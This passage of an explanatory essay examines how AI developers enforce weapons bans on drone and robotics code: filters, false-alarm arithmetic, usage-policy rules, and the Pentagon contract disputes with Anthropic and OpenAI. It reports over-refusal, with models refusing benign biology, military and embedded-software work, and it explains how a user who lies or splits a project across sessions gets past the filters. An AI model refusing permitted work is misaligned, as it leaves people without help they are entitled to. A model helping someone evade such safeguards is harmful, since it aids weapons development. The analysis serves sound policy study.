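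No account of the weapons cases describes such a return, but some of the people involved used other AI platforms, and Anthropic passed its findings to the companies concerned. A ban by one developer may achieve little if the user already has an account with another.

OpenAI also bans linked accounts. The Insider reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had blocked a network connected to Rybar, a Russian pro-war Telegram channel. This case doesn't show how OpenAI applies its one-line ban on weapons development to a request for tracking code.

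The worst effect of a ban on a weapon builder is probably losing an assistant partway through a project, and the loss is greatest if it comes early. Anthropic banned the Yemeni group after a test launch and the user in the radar case after 12 versions of the program, when both already had a good deal of work they could keep.

### What a filter sees and what an investigator sees

A classifier can act before the user receives anything, but it has little information to work with. Investigators have more because they can compare many sessions and accounts, but by the time they start, the user may already have the code.

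In the procurement case, a classifier might process only an email asking a distributor for the price of a magnetometer and giving a biomedical explanation, while an investigator could compare that email with the briefing to the director. Closer analysis of the email wouldn't have helped the classifier, because the decisive fact was in the briefing.

Anthropic says its own investigations into suspected weapons work found the activity in the four development cases. The radar case suggests that filters and investigators also depend on each other, since flagged content helped identify the user. Anthropic also used both automated safeguards and investigations to find the 832 accounts it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It doesn't separate the results of the two methods, so the figure can't show which contributed more.

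In that study, Anthropic found that the most dangerous accounts now stood out by "orchestration", meaning how they organised AI to do the work, rather than by technical skill. The Yemeni group's team of Claude instances is an example. Many law-abiding programmers now work the same way, so orchestration alone can't identify a dangerous account.

Investigators still have to decide what a user intends. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, describing "an incredibly nuanced situation" in biology. Anthropic didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research into a weapon. The same problem arises when someone building a drone that follows people gives a believable civilian reason for it.

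Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment, mentions that Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological threats. A broken filter produces no alarms, so it can look like a working filter with nothing to catch unless somebody regularly tests it with requests it should block.

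### Ninety real alarms and 9,999 false ones

Weapons projects are presumably rare among all the people who write robotics code, which makes even a good filter hard to use. Take the same invented mix as in the earlier example, 100 weapons sessions among 1,000,000 about robotics, but let the filter catch only 90 per cent of them. It still wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

Real alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90

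False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Share of alarms that are real: 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

About one alarm in 112 is real, and the filter misses ten weapons sessions. Catching more weapon builders would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because ordinary users trigger nearly all of them. For half the alarms to be real, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary session in 11,000.

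The developer has to decide what an alarm does. If it blocks the answer, it blocks answers in 9,999 ordinary sessions to stop 90 harmful ones. If it sends the session to a reviewer, at five minutes each the reviews take about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred harmless drone projects may also be inclined to dismiss the next one.

Counting alarms by account can help a great deal. Say a weapon builder spreads a project over 20 sessions, each so ordinary that the filter flags it only 10 per cent of the time. An engineer with a civilian project also holds 20 sessions, and the filter flags each of those 1 per cent of the time. The chance that an account collects at least two flags is 1, minus the chance of no flags, minus the chance of exactly one:

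Weapon builder: 1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.61

Civilian engineer: 1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.017

In a single session, the weapon builder is 10 times as likely as the engineer to trigger the filter. Over 20 sessions, the weapon builder is about 36 times as likely to trigger it at least twice. Investigators can therefore use repeated triggers to decide whom to investigate, even if the filter is too weak to justify blocking anyone.

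The calculation assumes that each flag is independent of the last, which makes the filter look better than it is. An engineer who builds net drones for an airport works on interception every day and may keep setting off the same alarm for the same harmless reason, so 20 flags provide hardly more information than one. A reviewer can fix this by settling the question once and recording the answer, so that the next alarm doesn't restart the inquiry.

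### How often do filters stop permitted work?

Anthropic's new classifiers screen for work on high-yield explosives and weapons development. When Anthropic announced them in September 2026, it argued that an imperfect filter it could keep improving was better than none. It didn't publish a false-positive rate, so nobody outside the company can replace the invented 1 per cent with a real number.

Anthropic reported that an older filter for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8 per cent of them in a preliminary test on synthetic conversations, with no false alarms. The company developed the filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic later used it on real conversations and described the early results as good, without giving a rate.

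A test with no false alarms is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A filter that wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of harmless conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none in a test of 1,000 (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million harmless robotics sessions would produce about 3,000 false alarms. Drone software is probably also harder to filter than nuclear physics, because a film-maker and a weapon builder may ask for the same tracker in the same words, whereas a student can usually discuss reactors without describing a bomb.

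Studies of other subjects give some idea of the problem. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of test prompts in August 2026, including many that look dangerous but aren't. The models refused almost none of these harmless prompts when they came from older collections. Jordan then gave the same models the refused prompts four more times, leaving out the plainly harmful ones. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of them on some tries but not on others, so a user may have to ask more than once to get an answer.

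Jordan also counted blocks by the developers' filters separately from refusals by the models, because a filter may block requests that the model would answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest rates of over-refusal of any recent model, but that rate doesn't show how often a separate filter blocks requests.

People picked the prompts in these collections because they look suspicious, so the results don't carry over directly to everyday robotics. Someone asking for help with a robot vacuum cleaner would presumably get even fewer refusals.

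Biology is closer to drone software because harmless and harmful projects share many methods. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 benign biological research prompts to each model five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of the 60 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25. Both refused dual-use prompts every time, so Sonnet 4.6 was at least distinguishing between the two kinds. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, refused no prompts of either kind in the standard version of the test. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a model can miss few threats by refusing almost every request.

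*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) is the study most closely related to weapons. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. Across 31 public models, outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8 to 98.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45.1 per cent and GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent.

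FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and argue that such models should never refuse. They consider all the questions legitimate because soldiers have lawful reasons to ask them. But Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit help with using weapons, so a usage policy may still forbid some of the answers. The refusals are therefore a mixture of false positives and correct enforcement, and the published rates don't separate the two. The rates do show that developers differ greatly in how they treat military language, so a civilian engineer who uses the same vocabulary may get help from one company's model and not from another's.

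Developers of embedded software, which runs inside devices, have complained about a different filter. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), an independent page that collects such reports, lists cases in which Anthropic's cyber filter stopped people from loading software onto their own hardware. In some cases, every later message in the session was also refused. Drone builders routinely load software onto flight controllers, so this filter could block them even when their work has nothing to do with weapons.

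Complaints from drone developers about the weapons classifiers themselves are hard to find, perhaps because the classifiers rarely affect them. Problems may also go unreported, since the classifiers are recent and a developer who gets no answer can easily try another company's model.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page about its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters, warns users to expect some false positives. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that, according to Anthropic, under 5 per cent of Claude Fable 5 sessions trigger a safeguard. That figure would include correct alarms as well as false ones. The article also describes how Mike Famulare, a global health researcher, set off the safeguards with a session that contained only the word "hello!".

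The system switched Famulare to an older model, Opus 4.8, without announcing it, but didn't cut off access to Claude. This reduces the harm of a false positive, because a film-maker who gets a slightly weaker model can still finish a tracker. It also makes a correct alarm less useful. In Anthropic's simulated tests, even its weakest model could write code that dropped a load on a fixed target, so switching to a weaker model would hold a weapon builder back only on the harder tasks.

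Stricter training of the model itself also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. If a weapons filter behaves the same way, a developer that wants to miss fewer rocket groups will have to block more film-makers, unless it gets better information about who is asking and why.

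## What does a ban on autonomous weapons mean in a military contract?

An AI developer selling to a defence ministry already knows who is asking and roughly why. A ministry usually negotiates its own contract, and the ban in it can be much narrower than the one in the developer's public usage policy. In early 2026, the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) fell out with Anthropic over a ban on autonomous weapons and reached an agreement with OpenAI that contains a different ban. The scope of such a ban depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon and on whether the ban extends to helping write the weapon's software.

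### Three definitions a contract can borrow

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Like the definition used so far, this one depends on who picks the target. An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

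In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, as long as the operator decides which targets or "specific target groups" to engage. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

| Use | Status under the directive |
|---|---|
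| An operator marks one vehicle and the drone steers itself into it | Semi-autonomous |
| An operator selects a particular tank formation and the weapon attacks it | Semi-autonomous |
| A drone searches an area for any tank of one model and attacks it | Autonomous |
| A ship's guns select and shoot down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from the special senior review |
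| An unarmed drone looks for targets for the artillery | Outside the directive |

The boundary between the second and third rows can move during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm sent after a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

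In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the person doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A landmine is a crude example under this definition, but the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

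A contract could also borrow a definition from the United Nations talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2025, an expert group's working draft described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), published before the treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, explained that they would discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement.

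Nations at the UN talks on AI weapons didn't agree to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the members settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. A company can still copy the draft wording into a contract, but it can't rely on a treaty to settle what the words mean.

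### They define a weapon, not its software

All three definitions describe a complete weapon and what people do or don't control, rather than a software component such as a tracker or a detector. The UN draft mentions components only as parts of the combination.

The Pentagon's directive does require the armed forces to test software, and senior officials to review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms are changed substantially. But these duties fall on the Pentagon and concern the whole weapon, so a supplier can't use them to determine whether a particular program is part of an autonomous weapon.

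Engineers may have asked an AI model for most of a prototype's software by the time of the first senior review. That review has to take place before "formal development", which in smaller programmes begins only after a preliminary design review.

A supplier often couldn't tell from its own code whether a weapon is autonomous. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise targets, track them and carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each attack. Removing that step would change the drone from semi-autonomous to autonomous, but the tracker could be identical, just as a filming drone's tracker stays the same when somebody changes the follow distance.

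The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either. It requires all weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and leave it to operate by itself. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases.

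### The two uses Anthropic refused

By January 2026, the usage policy for Anthropic's Pentagon work was already looser than its public one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

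This refusal was much narrower than the ban for ordinary customers, which covers software and components for any weapon. If "lethal autonomous warfare" means roughly what the directive means by an autonomous weapon, the restriction would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to write a tracker for a drone whose operator marks every target. The weapon builder in the opening example also plans to pick each victim by hand, but can't get the same help under the public policy.

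The government objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over them. In a memorandum, the Pentagon warned that the company might disable Claude or change how the model behaved during a war, and complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation.

The court found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts. The restrictions were purely contractual, so Anthropic would have had trouble noticing a breach, let alone stopping one. If a Pentagon engineer had used Claude to write target-selection code, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from somebody else.

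On 27 February 2026, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from certain defence contracts. The Pentagon formalised the designation in early March under two laws, and the courts have split over it. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on the designation under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

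The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but said the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In dissent, Judge Henderson thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

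Neither ruling depended on which software counts as part of lethal autonomous warfare. But while the Washington ruling stands, it weakens the position of any AI company that wants to write a stricter definition into a Pentagon contract.

### OpenAI's conditional ban

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract forbids the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the scope of the ban depends on those rules.

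If senior officials have approved a drone that selects its own targets, Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to control that selection, so on a plain reading the ban doesn't apply. The ban does apply if they have approved the drone only as a semi-autonomous weapon and a unit in the field lets it choose targets anyway, because the directive forbids that use without specific approval.

On this reading, OpenAI's clause mostly turns a breach of the Pentagon's rules into a breach of contract as well. That has some value, because it would give OpenAI legal grounds to object. But the clause doesn't forbid any autonomous weapon the Pentagon has properly approved.

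If the directive's "human judgment" were read more generously, as a form of human control, the clause would cover every autonomous weapon. Even then, a commander who weighs the risks and decides to launch may have exercised all the control that policy requires, so the result would be much the same.

The rules behind the clause may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September 2026, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version. OpenAI has said its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time of the agreement. If so, a looser directive wouldn't weaken the ban, but the two sides could still disagree about what the older text required.

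Besides the clause, OpenAI has defended this arrangement by saying that it keeps control of its safety filters, that staff with security clearances will be involved, and that its models will run only in the cloud. It can also argue that elected governments should decide how armies fight, that a contract tied to public law is easier to defend than one company's opinion, and that a ban has no effect if the Pentagon refuses to sign it.

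OpenAI's critics think these protections amount to very little. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Amodei had just lost the Pentagon's business and was writing about a rival, so the phrase proves nothing by itself. But the Congressional Research Service has no such interest, and its account of the directive supports the critics' main point, which is that a ban that applies only where policy requires human control is weak if the policy lets weapons select their own targets.

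### Can a model in the cloud help to arm a drone?

OpenAI's technical argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, and the company isn't supplying one. This is an obstacle for some weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link can't get instructions from a distant server, and jamming is common in Ukraine. The Russian freelancers who designed a drone swarm planned to put a language model on board.

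The definition of an autonomous weapon, however, depends on whether a person intervenes, not on where the computer is. A weapon with a working link could send pictures to a server and receive a target in reply. The delay would be too long for the last seconds of an attack on a moving car, but several seconds might not matter if the system were choosing among parked vehicles. If no person approved the choice, this would be an autonomous weapon, even with its model in the cloud. OpenAI would have to rely on its filters and the contract to prevent this.

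A cloud model can also write code that later runs on an offline drone. Andon Labs' office drone ran code that Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, had written beforehand, and the drones in Anthropic's simulated attacks worked the same way.

An engineer could use a cloud model in the same way for a weapon:

1. The engineer describes the camera, the computer and the task.
2. The model writes a program on a server.
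3. The engineer tests the program and copies it to the drone.
4. The drone runs the program, and the model takes no further part.

Cloud-only deployment keeps the model off the drone, but code the model writes can still run there. The Pentagon expects to use AI coding tools for its own software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, though such general guidance doesn't show that anyone is using OpenAI's models to write weapons code.

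OpenAI could reply that writing a program isn't the same as directing a weapon. That is probably a correct reading of its clause, which concerns what the model itself does. On that reading, the clause doesn't cover writing software, which is how models currently help most with drones. The Congressional Research Service noted in April 2026 that the Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon. That could remain true even if a model had written much of a weapon's software.

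Running the model on the developer's own cloud service does help with enforcement, because the developer can check requests with a classifier and, if the contract allows it, keep records for a reviewer. Anthropic had neither the prompts nor the risk scores from its Pentagon models. But a classifier at OpenAI would still have to detect weapons work in a request for a tracker, and under this contract it would also need information on whether officials had approved the finished weapon. A request for code is very unlikely to contain that information, which may be secret.

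### Spoken orders for a drone swarm

In early 2026, the Pentagon ran a $100 million contest that tested how far a company can limit its role in a weapon. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) says the aim was to develop software that turns a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions for many drones at once, in the air or at sea.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Two unnamed people said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. This reported limit concerns OpenAI and may not apply to others in the contest.

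Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about its restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The proposal may have been consistent with those restrictions, because a swarm that attacks only targets a commander has picked would be semi-autonomous, and Anthropic's restriction concerned autonomous warfare. Google withdrew in February even though its submission had succeeded. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) links the decision to an internal ethics review.

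Spoken orders are often ambiguous, so a model that translates them into instructions for drones often has to interpret them. If a commander says, "Stop the trucks at the bridge," the model has to decide which trucks the commander means, how far "at the bridge" extends, and whether "stop" means block or destroy. A wrong choice could send the drones to the wrong people, even though the model has no authority over targets.

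The developer could reduce this risk by having the software show its interpretation on a map and wait for the commander to confirm it. The commander would then have selected the trucks. The same translation software could also handle an order to attack any truck in the valley, but the drones would then select individual targets themselves, which makes the weapon autonomous under the directive.

A narrow contract ban may therefore allow the translator, but Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers would probably forbid it for an armed swarm because it would be software for operating a weapon. The translator's limited role matters under a ban on "directing" weapons, but much less under a ban that includes components.

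### Target lists that people approve

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, points out that a narrow definition of autonomous weapons leaves out an AI system that draws up a list of targets for a person to approve, after which a crew or a conventional weapon carries out the attacks. Under that definition, no autonomous weapon is involved because a person approved every target, however little that person knew about the choice of targets.

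The Pentagon's directive fits Asaro's description. It allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to identify possible targets and bring them to the operator's attention. A program that only produces a list of possible targets at headquarters may not be a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply to it. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover the list, and Anthropic's two restrictions wouldn't clearly cover a list of foreign military targets.

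Approval can become very thin without changing the legal category. Take an invented case in which one officer reviews targets for an eight-hour shift, or 480 minutes:

40 targets: 480 / 40 = 12 minutes each

960 targets: 480 / 960 = 0.5 minutes each

The officer might compare a recent photograph with an intelligence report in 12 minutes, but would barely have time to read the entry in 30 seconds. If 5 per cent of the longer list is wrong, the officer has to find 48 mistakes at that speed. A person approved both lists, so a contract that requires only that a person select the target treats them alike.

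Defenders of the narrow definition can answer that other rules still apply. The laws of war require commanders to take precautions in choosing targets, whatever software they use, and a good program might catch errors that tired staff would miss. A contract that banned every computer-generated list would also rule out software that flags hospitals and schools to keep them off target lists. These are reasons to regulate target lists separately rather than under a ban on autonomous weapons.

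Just Security notes that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after anyone aims and fires a weapon. Definitions centred on the weapon cover those steps poorly. A company that objects to AI-generated target lists would need to name target identification or target ranking in its contract, as Anthropic names "targeting" in its public policy, and perhaps specify what a person has to check before approving a target.

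## Which kind of rule sorts the hard cases best?

A public usage policy has to work for millions of people whose projects the developer knows little about, so the developer can't discuss with each of them what "target identification" means, as a company can when negotiating a contract with a ministry. The policy's rule on weapons can depend on what the code does, what the code is for, what the developer has reason to suspect, or who is asking. Most real policies combine these criteria, but testing each one separately makes its faults easier to see.

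### Four rules in their strongest form

A function rule lists code that the model won't write for anyone. A careful version forbids code that steers a machine into a person, vehicle or aircraft; aims or fires a launcher; arms or detonates an explosive; or releases a load from an aircraft in flight. Because the list describes physical effects rather than words such as "target", quoting a drone manual doesn't break the rule.

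A purpose rule forbids any code that the user is making for a weapon, even code that would be harmless elsewhere. A careful version defines a weapon as a device built or altered to injure people or destroy property by force, such as a camera drone with a grenade attached. Anthropic's current weapons clause is mostly a purpose rule.

Under a knowledge rule, the model helps until a warning sign appears, such as a fuse in the specification, a target that tries to escape, or coordinates in a war zone. The model or a reviewer then asks about the sign, and refuses if the user won't answer or the answer doesn't fit the project. American export law similarly treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

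Under a user rule, the developer checks who is asking and who they work for, approves civilians, and turns away armed forces, arms makers and anyone it can't identify. Righetti and Boulanin suggest a related check for high-risk robotics code in public repositories. People would have to identify themselves through a trusted source and say what they want the code for, as people who order custom-made DNA already do.

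### Eight requests

The eight requests below test the rules. Assume that everyone tells the truth, and that only the person who wants to detect tanks gives no reason.

1. A film-maker wants a drone to follow a cyclist who has agreed to it.
2. A mountain rescue team wants a detector that finds people in pictures from a drone.
3. A town council wants a detector that labels cars, lorries and buses in aerial images. In a second version of this request, an unknown user wants the same program with labels for several types of tank.
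4. A delivery company wants a drone to release parcels in flight over a marked spot.
5. A hobbyist wants a toy turret that tracks faces and shoots foam darts.
6. An airport's contractor wants a drone that fires a net at intruding drones.
7. A game studio wants a homing missile for a video game.
8. An arms maker wants payroll software.

| Request | Function rule | Purpose rule | Knowledge rule | User rule |
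|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-follower | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow after a check |
| Rescue detector | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow after a check, unless the team is part of an army |
| Vehicle detector, traffic labels | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow after a check |
| Vehicle detector, tank labels | Allow | Can't decide without a reason | Ask why | Depends on who the user is |
| Parcel release | Forbid | Allow | Allow | Allow after a check |
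| Toy turret | Forbid | Allow | Ask what it fires, then allow | Allow after a check |
| Net-firing drone | Forbid | Depends on whether a net gun is a weapon | Ask what it is for, then allow | Allow after a check, unless the contractor also works for an army |
| Video game missile | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow after a check |
| Payroll for an arms maker | Allow | Allow | Allow | Forbid |

If the aim is to stop weapons work and nothing else, all these requests should be allowed except perhaps the tank detector. By that measure, the function rule wrongly blocks three requests and the user rule wrongly blocks one. The purpose rule blocks nothing by mistake but leaves two cases undecided. The knowledge rule allows every honest user's request but requires asking a few questions.

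### Why the rules disagree

The tank detector is the same program as the traffic detector with different labels and training pictures, so the function rule allows both and would let an artillery unit have the tank detector. Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, recalls that Google made a similar argument in 2018, when it called the object detection software it supplied to the Pentagon's Project Maven "non-offensive". *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes the project's aim as detecting military objects of interest in the battlespace.

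Adding "recognises military equipment" to the forbidden functions would stop both the artillery unit and the journalist who counts wrecked tanks. The purpose rule separates the two correctly only if somebody knows which of them is asking. Under the knowledge rule, labels for military equipment are a reason to ask what the software is for.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes a homemade device similar to the toy turret, but with a real rifle. It used one of OpenAI's voice services to turn spoken orders into movements of the rifle. In a widely shared video, the developer announces an attack from the front left and front right, and the rifle aims and fires at nearby walls. OpenAI told Futurism that it had found the violation itself and had ordered the developer to stop before Futurism asked about it.

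The software for a dart turret and a rifle turret could be almost identical. A function rule that covers "a launcher" forbids both, and one that covers only "a firearm" can't be applied to the code, because the code may not show what is on the mount. The purpose rule permits the dart turret, but a hobbyist whose purpose was innocent when the model helped can later replace the dart gun with something worse.

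The game missile's code needs no camera, detector or estimate of the target's position, because the game already stores where everything is. It still looks suspicious because it is full of military words and may home in on a moving target using the same kind of mathematics as a real missile. A filter that searches for the word "missile" would block it, but a careful rule based on function would allow it because nothing physical moves.

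The user rule blocks the payroll software because it depends only on who the customer is. Anthropic's policy would allow the software. A supporter of the user rule could exempt office software, but would then be judging requests by function as well.

Deciding who counts as military is also hard. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, notes that states define the "military domain" differently, and that in some countries the armed forces also handle policing, border control and organised crime. Under a strict user rule, a mountain rescue team run by soldiers would not be allowed to use the rescue detector, but a civilian team doing the same work would.

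### What happens when someone lies?

All four rules look better than they are when users are honest. The weapon builder could claim to be a film-maker and ask only for the first program on the list.

The function rule allows the code because it does nothing on the forbidden list. The purpose rule forbids it, but nobody enforcing the rule knows that it applies. The knowledge rule allows it until the builder asks for something a film-maker is unlikely to need, such as help with a vehicle that is trying to escape. The user rule stops the builder only if the check turns up a connection to weapons work, because proof of identity doesn't show what someone will attach to a drone.

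A patient liar who wants only a tracker therefore gets past all four rules, or past three of them and a weak identity check. The rules differ in what they can do about the rest of the project. A builder who wants the model's help with the difficult parts, such as hitting a target that swerves, has to ask for something on the function rule's list and invent a civilian explanation for it.

### Scoring the rules

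The marks below are judgements based on the eight requests, the lying weapon builder and the enforcement cases.

| Standard | Function | Purpose | Knowledge | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer can decide from what the enforcer sees | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Different reviewers reach the same answer | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| It spares ordinary work | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
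| It survives a project being divided into parts | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| It covers the conduct that does the harm | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |

The function rule rates only "fair" on the first standard because a filter can check the code but may not have access to settings such as the follow distance. The rule does badly on divided projects because a user can ask for a detector, a tracker and a flight controller separately, then write the forbidden code that connects them by hand. Similarly, Daniel Bernstein published an encryption program without its encryption component.

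The purpose rule describes the harm well and still covers a component that someone splits off from a weapons project, but the person enforcing it often doesn't know what the code is for.

The user rule still works when someone splits a project across many sessions, because the check applies to the account. It does poorly on ordinary work because most people who write robotics code would have to prove they qualify, and some would fail because of their employer. It also gives approved users too much freedom. The Russian swarm team did mostly ordinary freelance work and might well have passed a check before the swarm project began.

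The knowledge rule is the only one with no "poor" mark, but it has just one "good". Its main weakness is that reviewers may disagree about what counts as a warning sign, and a published list of functions would reduce that problem. The function rule would do much less damage if a listed function led to a question instead of a refusal, because nearly all alarms come from ordinary users, and a delivery company can answer a question in a minute.

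### "The purpose is outside the code"

One objection to any rule based on code is that code doesn't contain its own purpose. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left in 2025, comes close to making this objection. Shoker thinks readers can interpret OpenAI's policy on the Pentagon's drone swarm contest in two ways, depending on whether they consider the speech model alone or the weapon system around it. Shoker also thinks people look for the weapon in the wrong place: "The least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger."

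That is a serious problem for a function rule that focuses on arming and release, because the rule would let the model write the vision system that finds the victim while forbidding it to write a simple switch.

The objection is weaker against a rule that also uses the conversation, the files and the account's history. The Russian team's labels and the Yemeni group's question about a failed launch were outside the flight code, but Anthropic could see them. A careful user can avoid leaving such evidence, so the objection still partly holds.

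Some manufacturers can also check after the sale whether their product is being used for a forbidden purpose. Boston Dynamics has developed ways to detect when its robot dogs carry or fire a weapon, or are near gunfire, according to *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the peace research institute SIPRI. An AI developer can't do the same, because it has no sensors on the drones that run its model's code.

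### Do broad refusals drive people to other models?

Many engineers object more to being blocked than to the principle. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in the engineer's own product. It found one that could be fixed with one line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption from the safeguards, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention. The engineer adds that criminals use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

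*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a similar block on a question about the settings of Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Both complaints concern cyber filters, but the same cause probably applies to robotics. Boulanin and colleagues explain that output filters commonly block harmless uses because they are too sensitive to certain words, and civilian drone software uses many of the same words as weapons software.

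Writing about research more broadly, Righetti and Boulanin accept that open robotics software helps armies and militias, but think closing it indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response". A model that refused all requests for tracking code would have much the same effect on a student or small company that relied on it.

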